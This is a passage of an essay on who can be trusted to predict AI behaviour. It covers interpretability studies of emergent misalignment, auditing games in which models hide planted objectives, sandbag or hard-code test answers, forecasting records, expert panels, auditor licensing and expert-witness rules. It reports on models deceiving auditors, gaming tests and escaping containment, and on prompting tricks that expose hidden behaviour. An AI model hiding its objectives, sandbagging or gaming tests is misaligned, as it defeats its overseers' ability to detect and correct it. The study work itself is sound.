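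Adding this feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from the malicious copies suppressed their misbehaviour. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed with it. The feature also separated all the malicious copies from the well-behaved ones among the fine-tuned models they examined.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features in four models whose weights are public. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to these features, they kept finding stories of villains and domination. The characters seem to come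 from the training text, as simulator theory implies. Training a model without those stories would be a stronger test.

So the explanation gives people a way to change a model's behaviour. Whether it also helps them predict that behaviour depends on how well they could have predicted it without the explanation. In one impressive case, Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions and found that the toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were bad. The model still scored zero on their misalignment test at that level, and misbehaviour appeared only at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature also became more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

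A warning from a sparse autoencoder is valuable mainly to an engineer who doesn't already know that 5% of the data is malicious, which is probably the usual situation with a large dataset.

Simpler methods also worked well. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and some of those that Wang and colleagues had rewarded for bad answers mentioned playing a "bad boy" persona there. Anyone who read that text could have formed the right hypothesis. Training on 120 examples of secure code almost entirely removed the misbehaviour that insecure code had caused, and a person could try this without knowing what was happening inside the model.

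Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, had questions that reliably produced it, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. An auditor looking for an unknown fault has none of these advantages.

### Searching for a fault nobody has described

In auditing games, people search a model for a planted fault without knowing what it is. In the best-known of these games, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective related to reward hacking (earning a high score in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and trained it not to reveal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that searched for the objective found it.

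Three successes out of four is good evidence that skilled people can uncover a planted objective. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the study's techniques also included prompting methods that need no access to the model's activations. The same teams also can't repeat the game, because they now know the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a second game, about models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. A single team of auditors examined ten models and could not identify the sandbaggers just by talking to the models and reading their replies. Taylor and colleagues warn that once people know which models are sandbagging, they can find methods that pick them out, but this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked beforehand. Interpretability researchers, like theorists, can fit an explanation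 to a result they already know.

Because fresh auditors were in short supply, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and hostility to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which made 56 models. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

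This design is close to the test that explanations need, because the same auditor worked with and without each tool. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The table shows how much, on average, the five interpretability tools raised or lowered that rate when added to chat.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model not to confess | Change in success rate |
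|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Examples of evasive replies | +6.7 points |
| Conversations displaying it | Examples of evasive replies | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing it | Evasion rewarded, confession penalized | −3.5 points |
| Conversations displaying it | Evasion rewarded, confession penalized | −3.8 points |

The tools helped the auditor with the easiest models but hindered it with the harder ones. One tool, which steered the model towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models produce descriptions of faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted effort on these false leads.

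The most successful tools did not look inside the model. One raised the success rate to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Another reached 53.2% by making the target write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply.

The second method worked especially well on models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When asked to write the user's part, these models wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then checked how the model treated people from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with the weaker training against confession. None of the interpretability tools helped with this behaviour.

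Simulator theory suggests why such a trick might work. If training against confession acts mainly on the assistant character, another character may give the secret away, so someone who thinks of models as Janus does has an obvious reason to try the trick. If people who use the theory come up with such methods more often than others do, that practical advantage would count in its favour, but nobody has made the comparison.

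No tool, including the prompting methods, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations and had been penalized for confessing during training.

A skilled person might also have made better use of the interpretability tools than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Taylor and colleagues (2025) thought people were still better than AI auditors at detecting hidden faults. The *AuditBench* figures therefore measure what the tools add for a fairly weak investigator, and may understate what they add for a good one.

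Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a comparison in which interpretability did better. Julian Minder and colleagues gave an AI investigator the differences between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and it identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than investigators limited to prompting the model.

In both Minder's result and the work on toxic personas, the researchers had a copy of the model from before the change and could look for what was different. *AuditBench* applied interpretability tools to the altered model without such a comparison. On present evidence, interpretability researchers are most credible when judging what a particular, fairly short piece of training did to a model. A disposition that built up gradually over months of training is harder for them to judge, because there may be no clean earlier copy to compare.

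## The case for experimenters and scored forecasters

Outsiders have to take the judgements of practised users and theorists partly on trust. Experimenters and forecasters try to reduce the trust required by treating a hunch about a model, however experienced the person who has it, as something to test. A hunch becomes evidence when somebody turns it into a controlled experiment, or into a dated prediction with a probability attached, because the result can then count against it.

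### What the controls in an experiment add

When Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions unrelated to security about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On its own, this result has at least three possible explanations. Fine-tuning on thousands of narrow coding tasks of any kind might weaken a model's earlier training in good behaviour. Perhaps insecure code causes the misalignment, regardless of why it was written. Or perhaps, as simulator theory suggests, the examples lead the model to act as a saboteur.

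The team trained two more groups of models to tell these explanations apart. One group learned from secure code and stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the problem. The other group learned from the same insecure answers, but the researchers rewrote the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting them. The misbehaviour largely disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't explain it, and the difference must come from the requests.

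No amount of conversation with the malicious model could have established this, because all three explanations lead to the same transcripts. Even a gifted user could only have guessed which one was right, and might have guessed wrong.

To guard against bias in its choice of questions, the team also fixed 48 more in advance. On these, the share of misaligned answers fell to about 6%. The effect remained, but quoting the earlier 20% as the model's general rate would have overstated it roughly threefold.

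Experimenters still need intuitions, because somebody had to suspect that the user's request mattered before anyone could test whether it did. A practised user or a theorist may be the most likely to suspect it. Experimenters object only to leaving such suspicions untested.

### How to score a forecast

Nobody can run a controlled experiment on the models of 2028. The nearest substitute is a dated forecast, stated as a probability and scored once the outcome is known, usually with the Brier score. If *f* is the forecast, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score for one question is (*f* − *o*)². A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

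Suppose that a cautious forecaster and a bold one both predict how a new model will behave. The forecasts and outcomes here are invented.

| Prediction | Did it happen? | Cautious forecast | Score | Bold forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model corrects a wrong date when the user insists on it | Yes | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
| It recognizes a well-known test | Yes | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.0025 |
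| It refuses a harmless request for a recipe | No | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| It invents a source in a list of ten | No | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| It praises a weak poem | No | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| **Average** | | | **0.172** | | **0.183** |

Both forecasters favoured the correct outcome on the same four questions and the wrong one on the poem. The bold forecaster was far ahead until the poem, then lost more on it than they had gained on the other four. If the model had praised the poem, the bold forecaster would have won with an average of 0.0025, against 0.132 for the cautious one, so caution does not by itself improve a score.

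The score rewards calibration, the match between confidence and results. If an event's true probability is *p*, a forecaster who says *f* can expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first part depends on how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster can't control it. The second part is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating or hedging. The bold forecaster was right four times out of five while claiming to be 95% sure. Claiming 80% each time would have scored 0.16, better than either forecaster managed.

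Five questions are far too few to show which of two forecasters is more skilful. Scores on different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because a forecaster who picks easy questions will score well.

Vague wording can also make a forecast hard to score. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an AI forecaster publicly scores ten predictions made that January, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of new theorems, the forecaster thought this prediction was clearly wrong, but on rereading it found the result more ambiguous. The AI 2027 team has also scored the dated predictions in its scenario, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events have moved at about 70–90% of the predicted pace. Scoring one's own predictions has risks, but readers can at least compare the original wording with what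 happened.

### What Tetlock found

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the cold war disagreed completely about how it was going. According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, this made him wonder what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock collected checkable political and economic forecasts from a wide range of specialists, waited to see which came true, and published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. Harford summarises the finding as specialists being, on average, no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

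Tetlock found that "hedgehogs", specialists who explained everything by one big idea, forecast less accurately than "foxes", who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Even the foxes did not beat simple statistical rules that extended past trends.

Tetlock later ran teams of volunteers in forecasting tournaments funded by an American intelligence research agency. He and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. So forecasting skill exists, at least over months, and people who had it could be identified by their scores when nobody would have picked them by their credentials.

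Much of the skill looks routine. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. He checked the definitions, then the starting figure, 0.27% in late 2024. He judged annual doubling a reasonable trend, which gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. Then he imagined that his forecast had been badly wrong and asked what would have caused the error. The median forecast among AI specialists was 7.3% for 2027, and Mayland suspects the specialists gave too little weight to regulation and manufacturing.

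### AI specialists and generalist forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock leads, has compared people like Mayland with specialists. In 2022 it gathered forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first scores, for the 38 of 172 questions that had been settled. Specialists answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters.

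Specialists and superforecasters both expected much slower AI progress than there was, and the superforecasters were further off. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. For an AI gold medal at the Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. If the gold medal is scored as a yes-or-no question, those forecasts get Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, which are close even though the specialists had thought the result nearly four times as likely. The Brier score does little to separate forecasts of events that people consider very improbable, and those are often the events that worry AI researchers most.

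Some of the AI specialists' advantage may have come from a general optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI. On both the AI and climate questions, specialists predicted faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

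Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The institute points out that many questions suited these rules because they were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

Since then the two groups have moved closer together. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a continuing survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, puts the same questions to AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers given nine months apart on how much AI will have changed society by 2040, using a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8. The specialists' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06,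 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median year for artificial general intelligence, if it comes this century, was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among specialists.

The superforecasters' agreement with the specialists adds little evidence if they changed their forecasts because of what the specialists were writing. Both groups also still seem to underestimate AI. In spring 2026, they forecast how long a software task the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed in May, the evaluation organisation METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

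Anyone who trusts forecasters solely for their scores now has to consider trusting AI systems for the same reason. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on the institute's benchmark and the best AI model had 0.101 (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's researchers could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a contest on another platform, ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was far too small to be meaningful (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

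### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Few specialists in AI risk have scores of this sort, so people argue about their track records using old essays and debates. The best-known argument is about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than almost anyone else to develop and popularize the idea that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. By 2022 he was writing as though this was practically certain.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel's clearest examples are old forecasts. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that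 would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Another example is Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky pictured a small group of programmers in a basement who would have a few deep insights and write a program able to improve itself, without needing much computing power. Hanson thought computing power and accumulated content mattered more. Recent AI has needed enormous amounts of computing power and data, so Garfinkel thinks Hanson's side has held up better on this point. Garfinkel's remaining examples are arguments about AI risk that Yudkowsky treated as nearly decisive and Garfinkel considers full of gaps, so they count as mistakes only for readers who accept Garfinkel's criticisms.

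Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. He also gave a roughly 50% chance that he would later want to correct something in the post. The selection is a serious weakness. A perfectly calibrated person who makes a hundred predictions at 95% confidence will get about five wrong, and a critic could list only those five. Someone reading that list couldn't tell this person from one who is wrong half the time. Garfinkel's list does support the narrower conclusion that Yudkowsky has more than once been very confident about dramatic, near-term technological change that did not come. The current warning has a similar form, so those misses are more relevant to it than a bad guess about an election would be.

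Yudkowsky, however, maintained in a 2021 exchange with the AI researcher Paul Christiano that he had done better than Hanson in their debate, judged by later events. He said that AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the programs that mastered Go, had surprised people who shared Hanson's view that progress would be gradual. He considered his early view of how important artificial general intelligence would be sounder than that of most early effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good. He also credited Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei with bold, correct predictions. Hassabis had foreseen that deep learning would work and that he could use it to master Go, and Amodei had foreseen that simply making language models bigger would produce systems like GPT-2 and GPT-3.

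Both sides can claim to have won the 2008 debate because neither man had attached probabilities to precise, dated events. Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project to write common sense into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel now considers a dead end. Christiano tried to get firmer predictions by offering to bet Yudkowsky about almost anything, and suggested topics including how often measurable trends would break and where AI profits would come from. Yudkowsky thought their forecasts for the next few years might hardly differ, because he expects life to go on much as usual until a sudden end.

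One critic of Yudkowsky's claims to foresight objected that they left too much room for interpretation, and demanded "Log score or it didn't happen". A log score is another way of grading probability forecasts. A defender pointed out that the same critic had eagerly shared Garfinkel's list, which was also unscored. The defender was right about that, since anyone who rejects loosely worded successes should also reject loosely worded failures.

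Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. Many people have cleaner records than Yudkowsky's only because they never made a large claim. Ngo added that some people state what their own reasoning suggests, while others first adjust towards what everyone else thinks. The second habit produces better-looking forecasts, but if everybody adopts it, people defer to one another and nobody contributes an original judgement.

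Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative but argued that this doesn't make his probabilities unusually reliable. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for this and then giving a lot of weight to the corrected view, because good overall pictures of the problem are rare. He thought lowering a claim's probability from 90% to 45% would seldom change which research a funder should support.

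Rohin Shah, also an AI researcher, answered that such differences can greatly change decisions. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, a figure Shah had heard secondhand as Yudkowsky's, then work to prevent extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them. A funder who believed the higher figure would have reason to abandon almost all such work.

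Ngo's case is convincing for someone choosing which arguments to read or which problems to study, because a brilliant idea is valuable even if nine others from the same person fail. It is much less convincing for someone who needs a numerical forecast. Originality cannot replace a scored record for that purpose, and neither Yudkowsky's admirers nor his critics have had such a record to use.

### Whether skill at short-range questions carries over

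Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano points to the main objection to scored forecasting. The questions that can be scored soon may not be the ones that matter, and people who are good at answering them may have no special skill at answering the important ones.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median specialist gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 but only 2% for 2027, because the prize's rules require two years to pass after a solution is published. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 volunteer mathematicians certified a proof of the Riemann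 hypothesis, one of the prize problems, that Levent Alpöge had found with Claude. Mayland had answered the question as written, and his 2% will still probably get a nearly perfect score, since the two years cannot be up before late 2028. But it would have badly misled anyone who took it as his estimate of what AI could do by 2027.

Forecasters may also predict AI systems' test results well but the consequences of AI poorly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews the predictions that 421 people made for that year. Their median forecast for the top score on a set of very hard mathematics problems was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical,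 biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. People who expected machines to surpass humans at every task before 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, so their accuracy that year is no reason to prefer either group's longer-term view.

The institute's 2022 tournament gave a similar result for the gravest risks. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The most accurate forecasters were not concentrated on one side of the argument, so an outsider can't decide how worried to be by asking whoever has the best score. Short-range skill may still be useful for long-range questions. Nobody knows yet whose estimates for 2100 are right, and only some of the 38 questions were about AI.

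The gap is wider still for AI behaviour, because almost all of these forecasts concern what models will be able to do, how widely people will use them and with what consequences. Very few concern whether a model will deceive its users or behave differently when it believes it is unobserved. A person could predict every benchmark score for 2027 and have no insight into either question. Researchers can test a more relevant skill by asking people to predict the results of experiments on models before running them, though such experiments cannot reveal a disposition that no known test brings out.

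Forecasters who disagree about the long run can look for earlier events that would change their minds. In another Forecasting Research Institute study, 22 people worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most shift their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The specialists who were worried about AI put that chance at 20%, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If a worried specialist says in advance which result would halve their estimate, and that result then occurs, outsiders can see whether the estimate changes.

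## The case for credentials and official appointment

Few people who have to act on claims about AI behaviour could assess a forecaster's scores, let alone an interpretability paper. The journalist Josh Marshall described this difficulty in *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* (Talking Points Memo, September 2026). He noticed that even the most respected people in the field talk about models as if they were human, with goals and strategies, so he mentally translates their statements into what the programs did. This removes misleading language but doesn't help him judge whether the statements are true.

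### What institutions can check for the public

The argument for credentials is that other people can do the checking Marshall can't. Examiners read a candidate's thesis, reviewers check a paper's methods, and a hiring committee compares the candidate with rivals. All of them know enough to catch mistakes that an outsider would miss. Anyone can then learn their verdict in a minute by confirming the degree or appointment. Credentials are an imperfect signal because, as Goldman pointed out, they rest on other people's agreement. But most people's realistic alternative is to judge by fame or fluency, which are worse signals.

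Appointed experts also put their reputations and positions at risk. They sign their own names and declare their interests, and the body that appointed them can dismiss them. A pseudonymous writer who turns out to be wrong, or to have a hidden interest, can start again under another name.

Appointment can make someone a better judge, because it often brings access to evidence that other outsiders lack. An official auditor may see training records and internal test results, and meet the staff who ran the tests. This access is probably the best argument for relying on official experts about changes in training and hidden dispositions, where outsiders have the least evidence.

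None of this shows that the people appointed can predict what a model will do. That depends on what the appointing bodies look for.

### The European and UN panels

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, provides for a scientific panel to advise the officials who enforce it. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked applicants for a CV, a statement of up to two pages and a declaration of their interests over the past five years. The Commission appointed 60 members in June 2026.

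More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places on the United Nations panel, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Secretary-General Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 people he had chosen.

| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A doctorate or equivalent experience, plus proven scientific impact | Outstanding expertise in AI or a related field |
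| Nationality | At least four-fifths from the EU and associated countries | All five UN regions, with at most two members of any nationality |
| Links with AI companies | No job or contract with a company that provides AI models | Members must disclose their interests |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Three years |
| Role | Advises regulators and can alert them to risks | Reports on existing research and has no regulatory power |

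Neither selection procedure tests whether candidates can predict a model's behaviour. The EU call lists relevant subjects, including forecasting and the tendency of some models to deceive, but applicants had to show their knowledge through their careers and publications.

The procedure still selected people who study these questions through experiments. The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In October 2026 the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of models.

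The nationality rule probably produces a different panel from one chosen only for skill. At most 12 of the 60 members can come from outside the EU and its associated countries, so specialists from the United States, home to most of the leading laboratories, compete for those places with specialists from Britain, Canada, China and everywhere else. However, the panel advises on risks that the European public would bear, and Europeans have some claim to a say in how much risk is acceptable.

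The panel's most important power is to send a formal warning about a model, called a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), this takes a majority of the members, or 31 of the 60. Suppose that a model is dangerous and that each member, judging independently, has a 60% chance of recognising the danger. A majority will then vote for the alert more than 90% of the time. If each member has only a 40% chance, the alert will go out less than 5% of the time. In practice the members read the same papers and talk to each other, so their mistakes will overlap and the effect of voting will be smaller. But it still matters a great deal whether each member's chance of recognising the danger is above or below 50%, and nobody has measured this for hidden dispositions.

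Predictive skill matters less for the UN panel, whose main job is to assess published research. Scholarship is a reasonable qualification for that. The two panels' judgements may not be fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern AI, co-chairs the UN panel and also sits on the European one.

### Auditors and the dispute over licences

In the United States, six AI companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised to hire an external auditor to check their safety work, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They promised to do so by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The promises are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,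 points out that the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

The underlying accord, which the companies signed in September, names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore pick its own. Under the accord, auditors assess whether a company's controls and monitoring work. The published commitments don't call for auditors to show that they can predict how a model will behave, and the job may not require it. An auditor could test a monitoring system by simulating a break-in and checking whether the system detects it, without judging whether the model would attempt one.

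*The FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July, would set stricter rules by requiring two kinds of outside check. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. The auditors would need "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. The very largest developers would also need a government-licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their plans are good enough. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in September.

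Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department but would not license them. The laboratories could pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, thought Anthropic's draft AI bill was fairly reasonable but called licensing auditors the bare minimum. He argued that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer laboratories the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his remarks alongside much angrier ones. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the company would soon propose requirements for evaluators and was still considering how to prevent "evaluator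 shopping". His reply appears in Zvi's second post, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Bullock is right about the incentive, because a ban on paying for a good result doesn't stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the following year. A licence would set a minimum standard, but only for the qualities it covers. PolicyRisk's summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions technical qualifications and independence from the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write regulations setting out the details.

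Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, says the government could also revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. This would add something like a track record, but it would be slow to form and lopsided. The approval of a dangerous model may be recognised as a mistake only after the model has done harm, while the rejection of a safe one may never be, because the model never goes into use.

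Regulators could test applicants sooner by giving them a set of models, some with planted faults and some without, and counting both the faults they find and their false alarms. Researchers have already built such models for the auditing games described earlier. Although a good score would show skill only at finding planted faults, regulators would learn more from it than from a CV.

A strict licence could also exclude useful people. The FRONTIER Act lets a licensed verifier hire specialists for part of the work, but they would have to meet the same rules on technical qualifications and conflicts of interest. A verifier might therefore struggle to hire one of the pseudonymous whisperers.

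### What a court asks of an expert witness

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert testimony in American federal courts, lets a witness qualify through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". Someone who has spent thousands of hours with a model could therefore qualify without a degree. But whoever calls the witness must also show that the testimony will probably help the court, that it is based on enough facts, and that the witness used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case.

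In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that a judge could ask whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, whether standards govern its use, and whether other specialists accept it. The error rate is closer to a track record than any criterion in the two panels' selection rules.

A later case, *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), dealt with experience. A family sued the maker of a tyre that had burst. Their expert had a master's degree in engineering and had worked at Michelin for ten years. He examined the tyre by sight and touch for signs of misuse, found too few, and concluded that a defect must have caused the accident. The trial judge excluded his testimony, and the Supreme Court agreed. The Court saw too little reason to think his method could settle this particular question, though it did not doubt his qualifications.

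A whisperer who testified that a model was secretly hostile would face the same difficulty. The notes to Rule 702 require witnesses who rely mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis. Saying "I have talked to hundreds of models" would not be enough. A person who had identified the hostile models in a blind test would have a much better answer. So would an interpretability researcher who could state how often a technique gives false alarms.

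These standards may soon matter for AI. According to Zvi, eight states suing OpenAI want a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. Lawyers on both sides of such a case would have good reason to call experts to testify about what the models might do.

Rule 702 is also limited because the judge applying it is usually a novice in the witness's field. Unlike most novices, judges have help from opposing lawyers, who are paid to find weak points in the testimony and can question the witness under oath. But the rule lets judges admit testimony without a measured error rate.

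### Hinton and the radiologists

Even a well-earned credential makes someone an expert on only some questions. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the kind of program that underlies today's AI. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, software would read scans better than they could. Radiologists are still at work, and Townhall, a conservative news site, cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

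Townhall also quotes Hinton's explanation from an interview in June 2026. He called the prediction "way early" and said it had failed partly because hospitals do more scans when software makes them cheaper to read. He had also misunderstood the job. He had assumed that other radiologists worked like a former student of his, who had a medical degree, didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

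The first reason may explain less than it seems to. Suppose a radiologist's reading makes up half the price of a scan and software halves the reading time. If hospitals pass on the whole saving, the price falls by a quarter. For radiologists to stay as busy, the number of scans would have to double, which is a lot to expect from a 25% discount unless many patients had been waiting for a scan. Hinton's second reason doesn't depend on more scans. If reading scans is only part of the job, radiologists still have the rest of it to do.

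In The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), the software engineer Bryan Cantrill uses the case to argue that experience with one kind of system, such as language models, gives people unearned authority on others, such as hospitals. He thinks this is especially dangerous in talk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe has many successive causes and nobody is an expert on all of them. American air-crash investigators send teams of specialists from many fields for this reason. Marshall makes a similar complaint about AI researchers who discuss intelligence and sentience without knowing the sciences that study them.

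The radiology case supports Cantrill's point about scope, but it is a much weaker reason to dismiss Hinton's views on AI itself, because both of the mistakes he describes were about hospitals and the people who work in them. This is Hinton's own account of his error, though, and it is convenient for him to place it outside his field. He also says that US regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans, but approval doesn't show that a system reads them better than a radiologist. His forecast about the software may therefore have been wrong too, at least about the timing. His advice to stop training radiologists would have been bad even if that forecast had been right.

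The same division is useful for warnings about AI, such as the claim that a model will help to start a pandemic. Whether the model would help is a question about AI behaviour. Whether anyone could make the virus from its instructions is a question for virologists, and how far the disease would spread is a question for epidemiologists. Hinton's knowledge of how neural networks learn bears on the first question but gives him no special standing on the other two.

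Cantrill recommends a RAND study of extinction risk and gives it considerably more weight than the laboratories' forecasts. RAND consulted specialists in biotechnology, nuclear weapons and other fields, but left out AI experts because it wanted to avoid predicting what AI would become able to do. It examined which abilities an AI would need to cause extinction, so its findings don't show whether future models will have those abilities or how they would use them.

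Cantrill also notes that OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 because of what he calls a pedestrian failure of containment. A security engineer is the right person to explain that failure, but their credentials don't cover why the models used it to escape, which is a question about AI behaviour.

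## How well specialists predict AI behaviour

People in all four groups believe that they, or the people they favour, can predict what a model will do before anyone has tested it. Researchers have only a few times collected predictions before an experiment and counted how many were right. Most of the questions were related to AI behaviour but not directly about it, such as which of two methods would score higher. None of these studies compares whisperers with theorists, or either group with superforecasters. They do show roughly how well people who work on AI for a living can predict results, which is less well than their reputations suggest.

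### Picking the better of two ideas

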